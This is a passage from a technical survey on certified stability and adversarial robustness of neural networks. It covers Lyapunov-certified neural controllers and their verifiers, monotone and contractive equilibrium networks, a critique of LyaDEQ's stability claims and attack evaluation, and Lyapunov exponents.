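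Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers reach much higher certified accuracies at this radius (36/255), from 61% to 73% even without generated images. FI-ODE's certificate must hold on the entire decision boundary, including parts that the image's trajectory never approaches, so it rejects some images that are safe. FI-ODE's true worst-case accuracy is between 42.3% and 67.5%. Forward invariance gives valid certificates for image classification, but it is not competitive with 1-Lipschitz layers.

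### The planar segway

The method is better suited to control, where staying inside a set is often the goal. Yujia Huang and colleagues trained a three-layer network to balance a planar segway, a vehicle that falls over without constant correction. V is a quadratic function ηᵀPη of the physical state, and training adjusts the matrix P together with the controller. The set of acceptable states, V ≤ 0.15, must remain forward invariant when each physical parameter of the segway differs from its nominal value by up to 2%.

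The gains of the physical equations are hard to bound tightly, so the certificate covers the boundary differently. It places a grid with spacing r over the state space and keeps the points close to the boundary. Boxes of width r around these points cover the whole boundary. A program called CROWN then computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each box that holds for all parameter values in the 2% range.

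CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range its input can take. For a ReLU neuron whose input v lies between −1 and 1, the upper line can be (v + 1)/2 and the lower line 0. Combining these lines layer by layer gives linear bounds on the output over the whole box. If the upper bound on the rate of change of V is negative in every box, the proof is complete.

The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 trajectories that stayed in the set. A projected gradient descent attack chose their starting states to break forward invariance, and in the second column it also chose the parameters. LQR is a standard method for designing linear controllers, and MBP is an earlier method for neural controllers by Donti and colleagues.

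| Controller | Nominal parameters | Worst parameters found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LQR | 96.2 | 92.8 | no |
| Robust MBP | 94.3 | 93.6 | no |
| Ordinary training | 58.0 | 50.4 | no |
| LyaNet's training | 90.2 | 52.6 | no |
| With boundary sampling | 100 | 68.9 | nominal parameters only |
| With adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | nominal parameters only |
| With both (FI-ODE) | 100 | 100 | all parameters within 2% |

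The attack results match the certificates in every row. The state never left the set under the fully certified controller, and the attack made each of the other controllers fail under the conditions for which that controller had no certificate. The proof also covers parameters that drift within the 2% range during a run, because it bounds the rate of change of V at each moment for every value in that range, but it does not cover a parameter that is off by 3%.

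Forward invariance is weaker than asymptotic stability. The certificate guarantees that the segway will not fall, but not that it will come to rest upright. Proving convergence also requires checking the interior of the set.

### Propose, falsify, retrain

Most work on neural controllers aims for convergence. The network maps the state of a physical system, called the plant, to a control input such as a motor torque. With the controller in place, the plant becomes an ordinary dynamical system, and a Lyapunov function V can prove that its state returns to the target.

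Researchers usually train V and the controller together in a loop. They first fit both networks at sampled states. They then search for states where V is not positive or does not decrease, add them to the training set, and resume training. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier must then prove that none exist. If the proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, and the loop continues.

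Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that earlier methods called computationally intensive verifiers during training. They instead train with gradient-based attacks, which need little compute and are much like PGD on images, and run the verifier only after training. An attack that finds no violation doesn't prove that the Lyapunov condition holds, but during training it only has to supply useful training states.

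### The verifiers

Satisfiability solvers search for a state that violates the desired property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. Solvers such as dReal can handle sines, exponentials and tanh by working with intervals, but only on a bounded region. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) notes that the unbounded problem is undecidable for such functions. Yang and colleagues add that these solvers perform poorly when the controller, the plant and V are all complicated, and that earlier work therefore verified only simple controllers.

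Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Fixing these variables makes the network linear. The method handles larger controllers, but the plant must be piecewise linear too, so engineers have to approximate its true equations. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends the method to quadratic Lyapunov functions. Its networks make V positive away from the target by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to verify.

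Branch and bound computes a bound over a box of states and splits the box if the bound is inconclusive. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x²/2, then dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for x between 0 and 1. On the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, interval arithmetic bounds the first term above by −0.01 and the second by 0.66. Their sum is positive, so the bound is inconclusive. On an interval from a to b, the same method gives an upper bound of −a² + b⁴, which is negative if b² < a. Splitting the original interval into five, with cuts at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.83, is enough to prove that dV/dt is negative from 0.1 to 0.9.

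Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with CROWN-style linear bounds and processes many boxes in parallel on a GPU. They extended it to trigonometric functions, so it can verify the plant's equations.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tighten the bounds further. They build V from 1-Lipschitz layers, which lets them bound its second and third derivatives. Limiting the gain of V restricts the choice of V very little, because V remains a valid Lyapunov function when multiplied by any positive constant. With these derivatives, they can approximate V's rate of change by a Taylor expansion, whose error shrinks much faster than the width of the box.

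*Hyperlyve* (2026) verifies candidate Lyapunov functions V that are networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes divide the state space into cells. V is linear within each cell, so only the plant's equations remain nonlinear. The method is sound and complete, meaning it accepts every valid Lyapunov function and no invalid one.

In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) take a fixed controller and search for V with semidefinite programming, without using boxes. They describe each ReLU neuron exactly, whereas LipSDP uses only a slope inequality. If v is the neuron's input and z its output, the exact description is z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. Tanh has no exact description of this kind, so they offer a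 substitute activation function that does. Their method requires a plant with polynomial equations.

### The problem at the equilibrium

In the one-dimensional example, no interval that touches 0 passes the test. If the interval runs from 0 to b, the bound on the rate of V is b⁴, which is positive however small b is. The test fails because the rate of V is exactly zero at an equilibrium, so even a tiny error in the bound makes the test inconclusive.

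Hu, Liu and Wang treat a small ball around the equilibrium separately. They use a satisfiability solver to check the states outside the ball and an analysis based on the linearized equations to cover those inside. Yang and colleagues keep the whole region but split boxes at the equilibrium, where they need the tightest bounds.

Another option is to give up proving convergence close to the target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, checks only states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ for an oscillator with two state variables. If V falls throughout this shell, trajectories that start there reach the inner region V ≤ c₁ and cannot leave it. The check does not establish what they do inside that region.

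### How large the certified region is

The certified region is usually a set V < ρ inside the box given to the verifier. Earlier methods checked that V falls throughout the box, then chose ρ so that the set did not touch the box's sides. Yang and colleagues show that checking the whole box wastes effort on states outside the set and makes the set smaller than necessary.

The verifier checks whether each state in the box either has V ≥ ρ or moves at the next step to a state in the box with a lower V. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ, and it may reach the sides of the box. Bisection searches for the largest ρ that passes this check.

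In their example, a controller moves the state x to 0.9x at every step. V is ‖x‖², and the box is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The old method certifies the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square, and the new one certifies the whole square. The difference would grow with dimension, because a ball fills less of the surrounding cube as dimension increases. It fills 8% in six dimensions, the number of state variables of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

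Yang and colleagues applied the method to such a quadrotor and to a pendulum whose motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* enlarges the region after training, without changing the networks. It raises the threshold on V step by step and verifies each enlargement. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

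### Sensor errors

A real controller rarely observes the full state. For example, a pendulum's sensor may report the angle but not the angular velocity. Yang and colleagues therefore train a third network, an observer, which estimates the state from the sensor readings. At each step, the observer predicts the next reading from its current estimate, then corrects the estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Yang and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that depends on both the true state and the estimation error, and they prove that both converge. They describe their networks as the first neural controllers and observers with formal stability guarantees for general nonlinear systems.

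The proof covers a wrong initial estimate but assumes that the sensor is exact. If the sensor is noisy, the predicted and actual readings differ even when the estimate is perfect, so the observer changes a correct estimate. The example with 0.9x shows the effect of a constant error. Its controller applies −x, and the plant adds a tenth of this to the state. If the sensor reads x + b, the next state is 0.9x − 0.1b, and the system settles at −b instead of 0. A small sensor error causes only a small displacement here, but near the edge of a certified region it could push the state out.

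### A wrong model of the plant

A Lyapunov proof applies to the equations the verifier was given, which never exactly match the real machine. Suppose the model's velocity is wrong by up to 0.05 and the gradient of V has length 2. The true rate of change of V can then be 0.1 higher than the computed one. Proving that V falls at a rate of 0.08 in the model would therefore not guarantee that it falls on the real machine, but proving a rate of 0.12 would.

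Wei and colleagues include this allowance in the condition itself. They add an unknown disturbance to the plant's equations, multiplied by a known matrix G, and assume that its norm is at most ε(x). V must then satisfy

⟨∇V(x), f(x, π(x))⟩ + ‖Gᵀ∇V(x)‖ ε(x) < 0

where π is the controller. This is the same idea as FI-ODE's condition, but it uses the gradient of V at each state instead of one gain for all states, and so demands less where V is flat.

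A disturbance that persists at the target rules out exact convergence. For dx/dt = −x + d with |d| up to 0.1, V = x²/2 is certain to fall only when |x| > 0.1, and the disturbance can hold the state anywhere within 0.1 of the target. Wei and colleagues therefore require V to fall only outside a small ball, and conclude that trajectories end up in a bounded set around the target and stay there. They tested the method in simulation on six systems, including an inverted pendulum with two state variables, a cart-pole with four, a planar quadrotor with six, and a robot arm.

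Hu, Liu and Wang start without equations for the plant, so they assume that its velocity is a combination of known functions and estimate the unknown coefficients from recorded data. If the data are exact and varied enough, the coefficients are exact. If the data contain bounded errors, many sets of coefficients fit, and V has to decrease for all of them. The list of functions may include unnecessary ones, but if it omits one that appears in the plant's true equations, the proof does not apply.

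Most guarantees for learned controllers depend on similar assumptions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain that the analysis treats model error either as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. Using a distribution gives guarantees that hold only with some probability. The paper lists no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error without a model.

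Even standard benchmarks simplify the plant. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included the planar quadrotor with its nonlinear equations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaces these equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that more verifiers can take part. A proof on this benchmark is about the approximation, and applying it to a quadrotor would require a bound on the approximation error.

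### Why the cost grows with dimension

Branch and bound has to cover the region with boxes. If it needs 100 boxes along each axis, a pendulum with two state variables requires 10,000 boxes and a planar quadrotor with six requires 10¹². The verifier can reduce these numbers by using large boxes where V falls quickly and small ones only where needed. Even so, halving the width of every box in six dimensions multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

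Tighter bounds help because they allow wider boxes. Suppose a proof works only if the error is at most 0.01. If a bound's error equals the box width, the boxes can be at most 0.01 wide. If the error equals the square of the width, they can be 0.1 wide, which reduces the number of boxes in six dimensions by a factor of a million. The higher-order bounds of Wei and colleagues use this effect.

The number of cells in *Hyperlyve* grows similarly with dimension. Fifty hyperplanes divide a plane into at most 1,276 cells, but they can divide a six-dimensional space into more than 18 million. Adding an observer doubles the dimension, because the estimation error has as many components as the state. For the pendulum, the dimension rises from two to four.

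In the quadrotor benchmark of the 2024 competition, verifiers had to check randomly chosen parts of the region, with a limit of 100 seconds per part when the controller observes the full state and 200 seconds when it relies on an observer. A proof for the whole region must cover every part.

No method can avoid this growth in every case unless P = NP. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller has only one neuron. Semidefinite programming does not need boxes, but its polynomials involve every neuron's output as well as the state, and it may fail to find a Lyapunov function that exists.

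A grid over the hundreds of features in an image classifier would need far too many points. FI-ODE can certify images only because its state has one number per class and the image enters as an external input. The grid then covers ten probabilities instead of 3,072 pixel values, and a bound on the gain accounts for every change to the pixels.

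## Equilibrium networks: convergence of inference and sensitivity to the input

FI-ODE starts every image from the same state and lets the image act as a constant drive. Equilibrium networks also work this way, but their answer comes from the state at which the computation settles. Such a network applies one layer f repeatedly, zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, x), and passes the fixed point

z* = f(z*, x)

to a final layer that computes the class scores. Training needs only z* and not the states on the way to it, so its memory use does not grow with the number of iterations.

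The fixed point z* attracts nearby states, which affects whether the iteration converges but doesn't determine how far z* moves when the input x changes. Researchers expected this attraction to make the networks resist small changes to the input, but experiments contradicted this, as *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) recounts.

### Fast convergence with a large gain

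The iteration zₖ₊₁ = 0.5zₖ + 10x converges quickly to z* = 20x from any starting state. Each step halves the remaining error, so 20 steps reduce it about a millionfold. But the gain from x to z* is 20, so a change of 0.1 in x moves z* by 2.

For a general layer, differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) gives the sensitivity

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

with both derivatives taken at z*. In the example this is (1 − 0.5)⁻¹ × 10 = 20. A unit change in x adds 10 to the state directly, and the feedback then adds 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20.

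The speed of convergence near z* depends only on ∂f/∂z. If the weight 0.5 were 0.99, the iteration would be slow and the gain would be 1,000, so slow convergence can be a sign of high sensitivity. But fast convergence does not limit ∂f/∂x. If f has gain q < 1 in z and gain ℓ in x, the gain from x to z* is at most ℓ/(1 − q), and q < 1 is enough for convergence. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) limits the gain in z and notes that for this purpose "the processing of the input can be ignored". That is correct for convergence, but it does not limit ℓ. The same applies to any network that repeats a layer until it settles, including looped language models.

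### One fixed point from a monotone layer

For an arbitrary layer, a fixed point may not exist, and there may be several. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, restrict the weights so that there is always exactly one. Their layer gives the equation

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where σ is an activation function such as the ReLU. They require, for some m > 0 and every vector d,

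⟨d, (I − W)d⟩ ≥ m‖d‖²

This condition makes I − W strongly monotone. It limits how much a change in the state can reinforce itself, but it allows strong negative feedback. For example, a single neuron with W = −2 satisfies it with m = 3.

Plain iteration can fail for such a neuron. With a total input of 3, the equation is z = relu(−2z + 3), and its solution is z = 1. Starting from 0, plain iteration produces 3, 0, 3, 0 and never settles. Winston and Kolter therefore use other solvers, of which the simplest is the damped iteration

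z → σ((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

This form is for the ReLU; other activation functions need a small adjustment that depends on α. With α = 1/3, the iteration reaches z = 1 in one step.

To prove convergence, let L be the norm of I − W. Before the ReLU, one damped step multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², and the ReLU cannot increase the distance. If α < 2m/L², this factor is below 1 and the step is a contraction. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the step from any starting state converges to that point.

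If L is much larger than m, convergence can be slow. With m = 1 and L = 10, the best guarantee is that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 0.99, so reducing an error a thousandfold may take about 1,400 steps. Winston and Kolter found that L grows during training. They trained their networks with Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α but requires inverting a matrix that contains W.

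To keep the condition true throughout training, they write

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

with unconstrained matrices A and B. Then ⟨d, (I − W)d⟩ = m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖², because the terms with B cancel. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes this as a recipe for building in a target margin m. The margin also protects against rounding the weights: if rounding changes W by a matrix of norm less than m, the network still has exactly one fixed point.

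The guarantee made training much more reliable. Ordinary equilibrium networks of the same structure diverged within a few epochs, even when Winston and Kolter allowed the solver 300 iterations. Their largest monotone network reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they did not test robustness.

### What the monotone condition implies about the input

Winston and Kolter place no constraint on U, the matrix through which the input enters. Multiplying U by 100 does not affect the convergence guarantee, but it can make the equilibrium z* 100 times as sensitive to the input.

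The condition does lead to a gain bound once the norm of U is known. Let the input change by Δx and the fixed point by Δz. The activation function satisfies the slope inequality that LipSDP uses, so

⟨Δz, WΔz + UΔx − Δz⟩ ≥ 0

Rearranging and applying the monotone condition gives

m‖Δz‖² ≤ ⟨Δz, (I − W)Δz⟩ ≤ ⟨Δz, UΔx⟩ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δz‖‖Δx‖

and therefore ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖. Pabbaraju and colleagues published this bound in 2021. For W = 0.5 and U = 10, it gives 10/0.5 = 20, which is exact.

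A larger m tightens the bound. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) credit Pabbaraju and colleagues with using a larger m to train networks with small ℓ2 gain. But the bound depends on the ratio of ‖U‖ to m, so training can undo the benefit by enlarging U. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* limits the gain more directly, by building the limit into the weights.

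### Contraction in the ℓ∞ norm

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, replace the Euclidean condition with one for the ℓ∞ norm. Their network, NEMON, has the same layer, and its condition on the weights is that for some positive numbers ηᵢ, the quantity

μ = maxᵢ ( Wᵢᵢ + Σ |Wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ ), with the sum over all j other than i

is below 1. The diagonal entries keep their signs, so here too a neuron may inhibit itself strongly. An earlier method by El Ghaoui and colleagues requires every row of absolute weights to sum to less than 1, which excludes W = −2.

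If μ < 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the iteration z → (1 − α)z + ασ(Wz + Ux + b) converges to it for small enough α. When no diagonal entry of W is negative, α can be 1, which gives plain iteration. For W = −2, the theorem guarantees convergence for α up to 1/3.

Neither this condition nor the monotone one implies the other. Suppose one neuron feeds nine others with weight 0.9 and there are no other connections. Then μ is at most 0.9, but the symmetric part of W has an eigenvalue of 1.35, so the monotone condition fails. Conversely, two neurons that feed each other with weights 5 and −5 satisfy the monotone condition with m = 1, but no choice of the numbers ηᵢ brings μ below 5.

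With all ηᵢ equal to 1, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the gain from the input to the fixed point, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, is at most

‖U‖ / (1 − max{μ, 0})

Here ‖U‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of U. For the example with gain 20, the bound is again 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The final layer multiplies the bound by its gain, and any direct connection from the input to the output adds a term. Dividing half the margin by the resulting bound gives a certified ℓ∞ radius, with no conversion from the ℓ2 norm.

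Jafarpour and colleagues also add an upper estimate of this bound to the training loss, so training limits U as well as W. On MNIST, a small penalty lowered the bound by two orders of magnitude. They tested robustness there with image inversion, which moves every pixel towards its negative. This is a weak test because the attack does not adapt to the network.

On CIFAR-10, NEMON had higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than the monotone network. The certified comparison is biased towards NEMON, however, because the monotone network's bound is that of Pabbaraju and colleagues multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, a factor of about 55. Part of NEMON's advantage in certified accuracy may come from this conversion.

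### Sharper contraction conditions

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, look for the largest set of weights for which they can guarantee contraction. They study recurrent networks, including the continuous-time equation

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b)

Its equilibria are the fixed points of the layer. Their certificate for a contraction rate c consists of a positive definite matrix P and a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries for which

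| | |
|---|---|
| −2(1 − c)P | P + WᵀQ |
| P + QW | −2Q |

has no positive eigenvalues. Q plays the part of the multipliers in LipSDP, and P defines the norm in which trajectories approach each other. For the neuron with W = −2, P = 1 and Q = ½ make the off-diagonal entries zero, so the certificate holds with c = 1. The differential equation therefore contracts although plain iteration does not converge.

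Gokhale and colleagues show more generally that more weight matrices satisfy the condition in continuous time than in discrete time, and that still more do if the analysis uses the fact that activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never decrease. They also turn the condition into a formula for W with unconstrained parameters, as Winston and Kolter did for the monotone condition.

The certificate does not limit the gain ℓ through U, so the bound ℓ/c on the effect of a change in the input can still be large.

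Gokhale and colleagues also let the weights of their implicit networks depend on the input, and they derive a local gain bound for these networks. A global bound may not exist. For example, the iteration for z = w(x)z + x, where w(x) never exceeds 0.9, contracts for every x. Its fixed point is z* = x/(1 − w(x)), and the derivative of z* contains the term x·w′(x)/(1 − w(x))². If w keeps oscillating as x grows, this term grows without limit. Gokhale and colleagues report competitive clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

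Their separation principle applies contraction to the observers and controllers of the previous section. Suppose the plant would contract at rate c_K if the controller received the plant's true state, and the observer contracts at rate c_O. Under mild conditions on the gains, the combined system then converges to its equilibrium from every starting state, even if it does not contract as a whole. The theorem also bounds the effect of a wrong initial estimate. For c_K = 1, c_O = 2 and a gain of 3 from estimation error to plant velocity, an initial error of 1 moves a plant that starts at equilibrium at most 0.75 away from it. Unlike the region-by-region proofs for neural controllers, this result is global, but it assumes both contraction conditions hold everywhere.

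### Certified accuracy of a monotone network

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for a monotone network with 87 ReLU neurons and m = 20, on the first 100 MNIST test images. Like Detailleur and colleagues, they describe each ReLU exactly with polynomial constraints and then relax the problem to a semidefinite program. Their robustness model bounds the difference between two class scores over all perturbations of one image. Their ellipsoid model encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid, and their Lipschitz model gives a single bound on the gain that holds for all images.

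The table gives the percentage of images each method certified, and the last column gives the percentage that survived PGD. Radii are measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm and radius | ‖U‖/m bound | Lipschitz model | Ellipsoid model | Robustness model | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 91 | 91 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, 0.01 | 0 | 24 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 82 |
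| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

At the ℓ2 radius, the ellipsoid and robustness models both certify 99 of the 100 images, and the network misclassifies the remaining one even without an attack. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the worst-case accuracy is somewhere between 24% and 82%.

In the ℓ2 norm, the simple bound on the gain of the whole network is 4.80, nearly as good as the Lipschitz model's 4.67, which took about half an hour to compute. In the ℓ∞ norm, the converted simple bound is 824 and the direct bound is 109. Conversion alone can therefore make a bound more than seven times too high, which supports the doubt about NEMON's comparison with the monotone network.

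The most successful certificate is also the slowest per image. In Semi-MonDeq, the method from the comparison with FI-ODE, the robustness model takes about 1,350 seconds per image and the ellipsoid model about 500.

Chen and colleagues conclude that monotone networks are much more robust to ℓ2 than to ℓ∞ perturbations. But they compare the two at equal radii, and on MNIST a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 can have an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so nearly any image classifier would look less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations.

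Interval bound propagation takes less computation. It replaces each number with a range and computes the range of the next state from the ranges of the current state and the input. For z = relu(0.5z + 10x) with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the range of z settles at 18 to 22, which is exact. With negative feedback, the range can be much too wide. For z = relu(−2z + x) with x between 2.9 and 3.1, the true fixed point lies between 0.97 and 1.03, but the range settles at 0 to 3.1 because the calculation treats the z on each side of the equation as independent.

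Wei and Kolter modified the monotone layer in 2021 so that interval arithmetic gives usable bounds on its output. Other researchers later tested their network, IBP-MonDEQ, under PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which measures empirical rather than certified accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 94.6% on MNIST and 23.6% on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy was 80.3%.

### LyaDEQ

Those tests come from *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024), in which Chu, Wei and colleagues tried to make equilibrium networks robust with a Lyapunov function. Their network, LyaDEQ, first reduces the image to 64 or 128 features. An equilibrium layer then computes a fixed point, which passes through a Lyapunov module and then an orthogonal layer.

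The module treats F(z) = f(z, x) − z as the velocity of a dynamical system. It uses a learned function V that is zero at z = 0 and positive elsewhere, and it corrects the velocity to

F̂(z) = F(z) − ∇V(z) · max{0, ⟨∇V(z), F(z)⟩ + αV(z)} / ‖∇V(z)‖²

The correction removes just enough of the velocity along ∇V to make V fall at a rate of at least αV. Chu and colleagues conclude from this that the fixed points of the equilibrium layer become exponentially stable.

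The conclusion does not follow, because V has its minimum at zero, not at the fixed point z*. At an equilibrium F̂ is zero, so V cannot be falling there. If α is positive, the condition then requires V = 0, and hence z = 0, so zero is the only equilibrium the corrected system can have, whatever the image. Running the system until it settled would erase the differences between classes, as in SONet.

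LyaDEQ appears from the formulas to apply the correction only once, to the z* that the solver returns. If so, it avoids this loss. But F(z*) is zero at an exact fixed point, so with V(z) = ‖z‖² the module outputs −(α/2)z*, a rescaled copy of its input. A learned V makes the output a more complicated function of z*, but still doesn't guarantee stability.

Even if the proof were valid for every z*, the theorem would cover only changes to the starting state, because Lyapunov stability compares trajectories of one system with x held fixed. An attacker cannot change the starting state, since the solver starts from z = 0 for every image. The attacker changes x, which changes F and moves the fixed point. Chu and colleagues describe their guarantee as resistance to "minor initial perturbations" and explain it through perturbations of z, but they do not bound how far z* moves when the image changes.

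The orthogonal layer is supposed to move the fixed points of different classes further apart. But an orthogonal matrix preserves distances, or can reduce them if it has fewer outputs than inputs, so any benefit must come from the layer's effect on training. On MNIST, adding the layer to LyaDEQ raised accuracy under PGD from 23% to 50%, but adding it to an ordinary equilibrium network lowered accuracy from 45% to 30%.

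### LyaDEQ under attack

Chu and colleagues tested LyaDEQ with PGD and with I-FGSM, a similar attack that starts from the unperturbed image instead of a random point near it. Each step changed every pixel by 1/255, with two steps at a radius of 2/255 and ten at 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD at these two radii:

| Data set | LyaDEQ, clean | LyaDEQ, 2/255 | LyaDEQ, 8/255 | Equilibrium network, 2/255 | Equilibrium network, 8/255 |
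|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.59 | 50.72 | 50.35 | 45.98 | 45.23 |
| SVHN | 95.21 | 71.35 | 70.47 | 67.06 | 51.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.87 | 45.04 | 43.96 | 33.37 | 11.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.30 | 21.86 | 19.55 | 11.85 | 3.10 |

At 8/255, LyaDEQ beats the ordinary equilibrium network on all four data sets, by 33 points on CIFAR-10. Chu and colleagues take the small difference in accuracy between the radii as a strength of LyaDEQ, but it more likely comes from a fault in the attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack with two small steps lowers LyaDEQ's accuracy by 43 points, while one with four times the radius and five times as many steps lowers it by only one point more. A network this sensitive to a tiny perturbation should lose much more accuracy under a larger one.

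The combination with TRADES gives another reason for doubt. At 8/255, it kept 72.4% accuracy under I-FGSM but only 48.3% under PGD. The formulas for the two attacks differ only in the starting point, so a gap of 24 points suggests that the gradients are unreliable.

### Attacks that follow the solver

Gradients can mislead an attack on an equilibrium network because the sensitivity formula is valid only at a true fixed point, and a solver may stop before reaching one. For example, the function f(z, x) = −2z + x has its fixed point at z = x/3. If a network runs two plain iterations from zero and stops, its output is −x. The formula gives a derivative of 1/3, but the output's actual derivative is −1, so an attacker who follows the formula moves x in the wrong direction.

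Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found this problem in practice. They trained an equilibrium network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with eight solver iterations per image. The solver did not converge, and the difference between f(z, x) and z was still more than 75% of the size of f(z, x). PGD with the formula's gradient raised the network's accuracy from 78.2% on clean images to 80.0%. Accuracy fell to 37.1% when they instead differentiated through a few extra iterations of the layer, and to 6.0% under the gradient-free Square attack.

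More iterations restored the fixed point, but the gradient still bypassed the solver's intermediate states. Yang and colleagues use two methods to estimate gradients at these states too. The first updates a gradient estimate alongside each solver step, reusing the solver's approximation of the inverse Jacobian. The second applies the layer a few more times to an intermediate state and differentiates through those applications. An attack can then use the gradient from one state or the average over several.

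These attacks matter most when a defence reads its answer from an intermediate state. For one network with 50 solver iterations, stopping early appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from about 37% to about 75%. An attack through the intermediate states reduced the 75% to 12.4%. Averaging the states held up better, and Yang and colleagues use it in their comparison with ordinary networks of similar size, all adversarially trained:

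| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Equilibrium network, 10 million weights | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Equilibrium network, 48 million weights | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium networks competitive. AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, but PGD reduced the accuracy of both equilibrium networks more, so their accuracies under AutoAttack are too high. Judged by the lower accuracy in each row, both are slightly less robust than their ordinary counterparts, so having a fixed point brought no visible advantage. Without adversarial training, an equilibrium network with 92.5% clean accuracy fell to 0% under ordinary ten-step PGD.

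Chu and colleagues cite this work but did not test LyaDEQ in the same way. They report no attack through intermediate states, no comparison of gradient estimates and no gradient-free attack. The gradient-free Square attack would be the easiest to add, since it works whether or not the solver has converged.

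## Measuring the growth of perturbations with Lyapunov exponents

The Jacobian used in gradient-based attacks also shows how fast small changes grow as they pass through a network. A Lyapunov exponent summarizes this growth as the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. It is positive when the trajectories move apart and negative when they approach each other. Unlike the gain bounds in earlier sections, an exponent is measured at one input and gives no guarantee for other inputs, but it can be computed for any network with differentiable layers.

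### From the Jacobian to an exponent

Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the first L layers at the input x. By the chain rule it is the product of the layers' own Jacobians, and for a fully connected layer each of these is a weight matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. With σ₁(J(x)) as the largest singular value of J(x), the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ(x) = (1/L) ln σ₁(J(x))

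so an infinitesimal change in the worst direction grows by a factor of e^(Lλ). For a neural ODE, the running time T replaces L.

The classical exponent is the limit of this quantity as the number of steps goes to infinity, and under suitable conditions the limit does not depend on the starting state. A trained network stops after a fixed number of layers, so its exponent varies with the input.

For the equation dx/dt = x − x³ with running time T = 5, the Lyapunov exponent is exactly 1 at the basin boundary x₀ = 0 and about −1.58 at x₀ = 0.5. At T = 0.2, the exponent at x₀ = 0.5 is +0.13, because nearby trajectories separate at first and converge only later. At T = 5, only inputs within 0.035 of the boundary have a positive exponent, so a plot of the exponent against the input has a narrow peak there.

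### Order and chaos in random networks

Exponents entered the study of neural networks through networks with random weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to work by Sompolinsky and colleagues in 1988 on random recurrent networks that become chaotic. Deep networks also start training with random weights. Suppose that each layer has N neurons and that its weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s²/N. On average, the layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference by

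χ = s² × (mean squared slope of the activation function)

and the exponent is therefore ½ ln χ. Mean-field theory, which physicists developed for systems with very many interacting parts, makes this exact as N goes to infinity.

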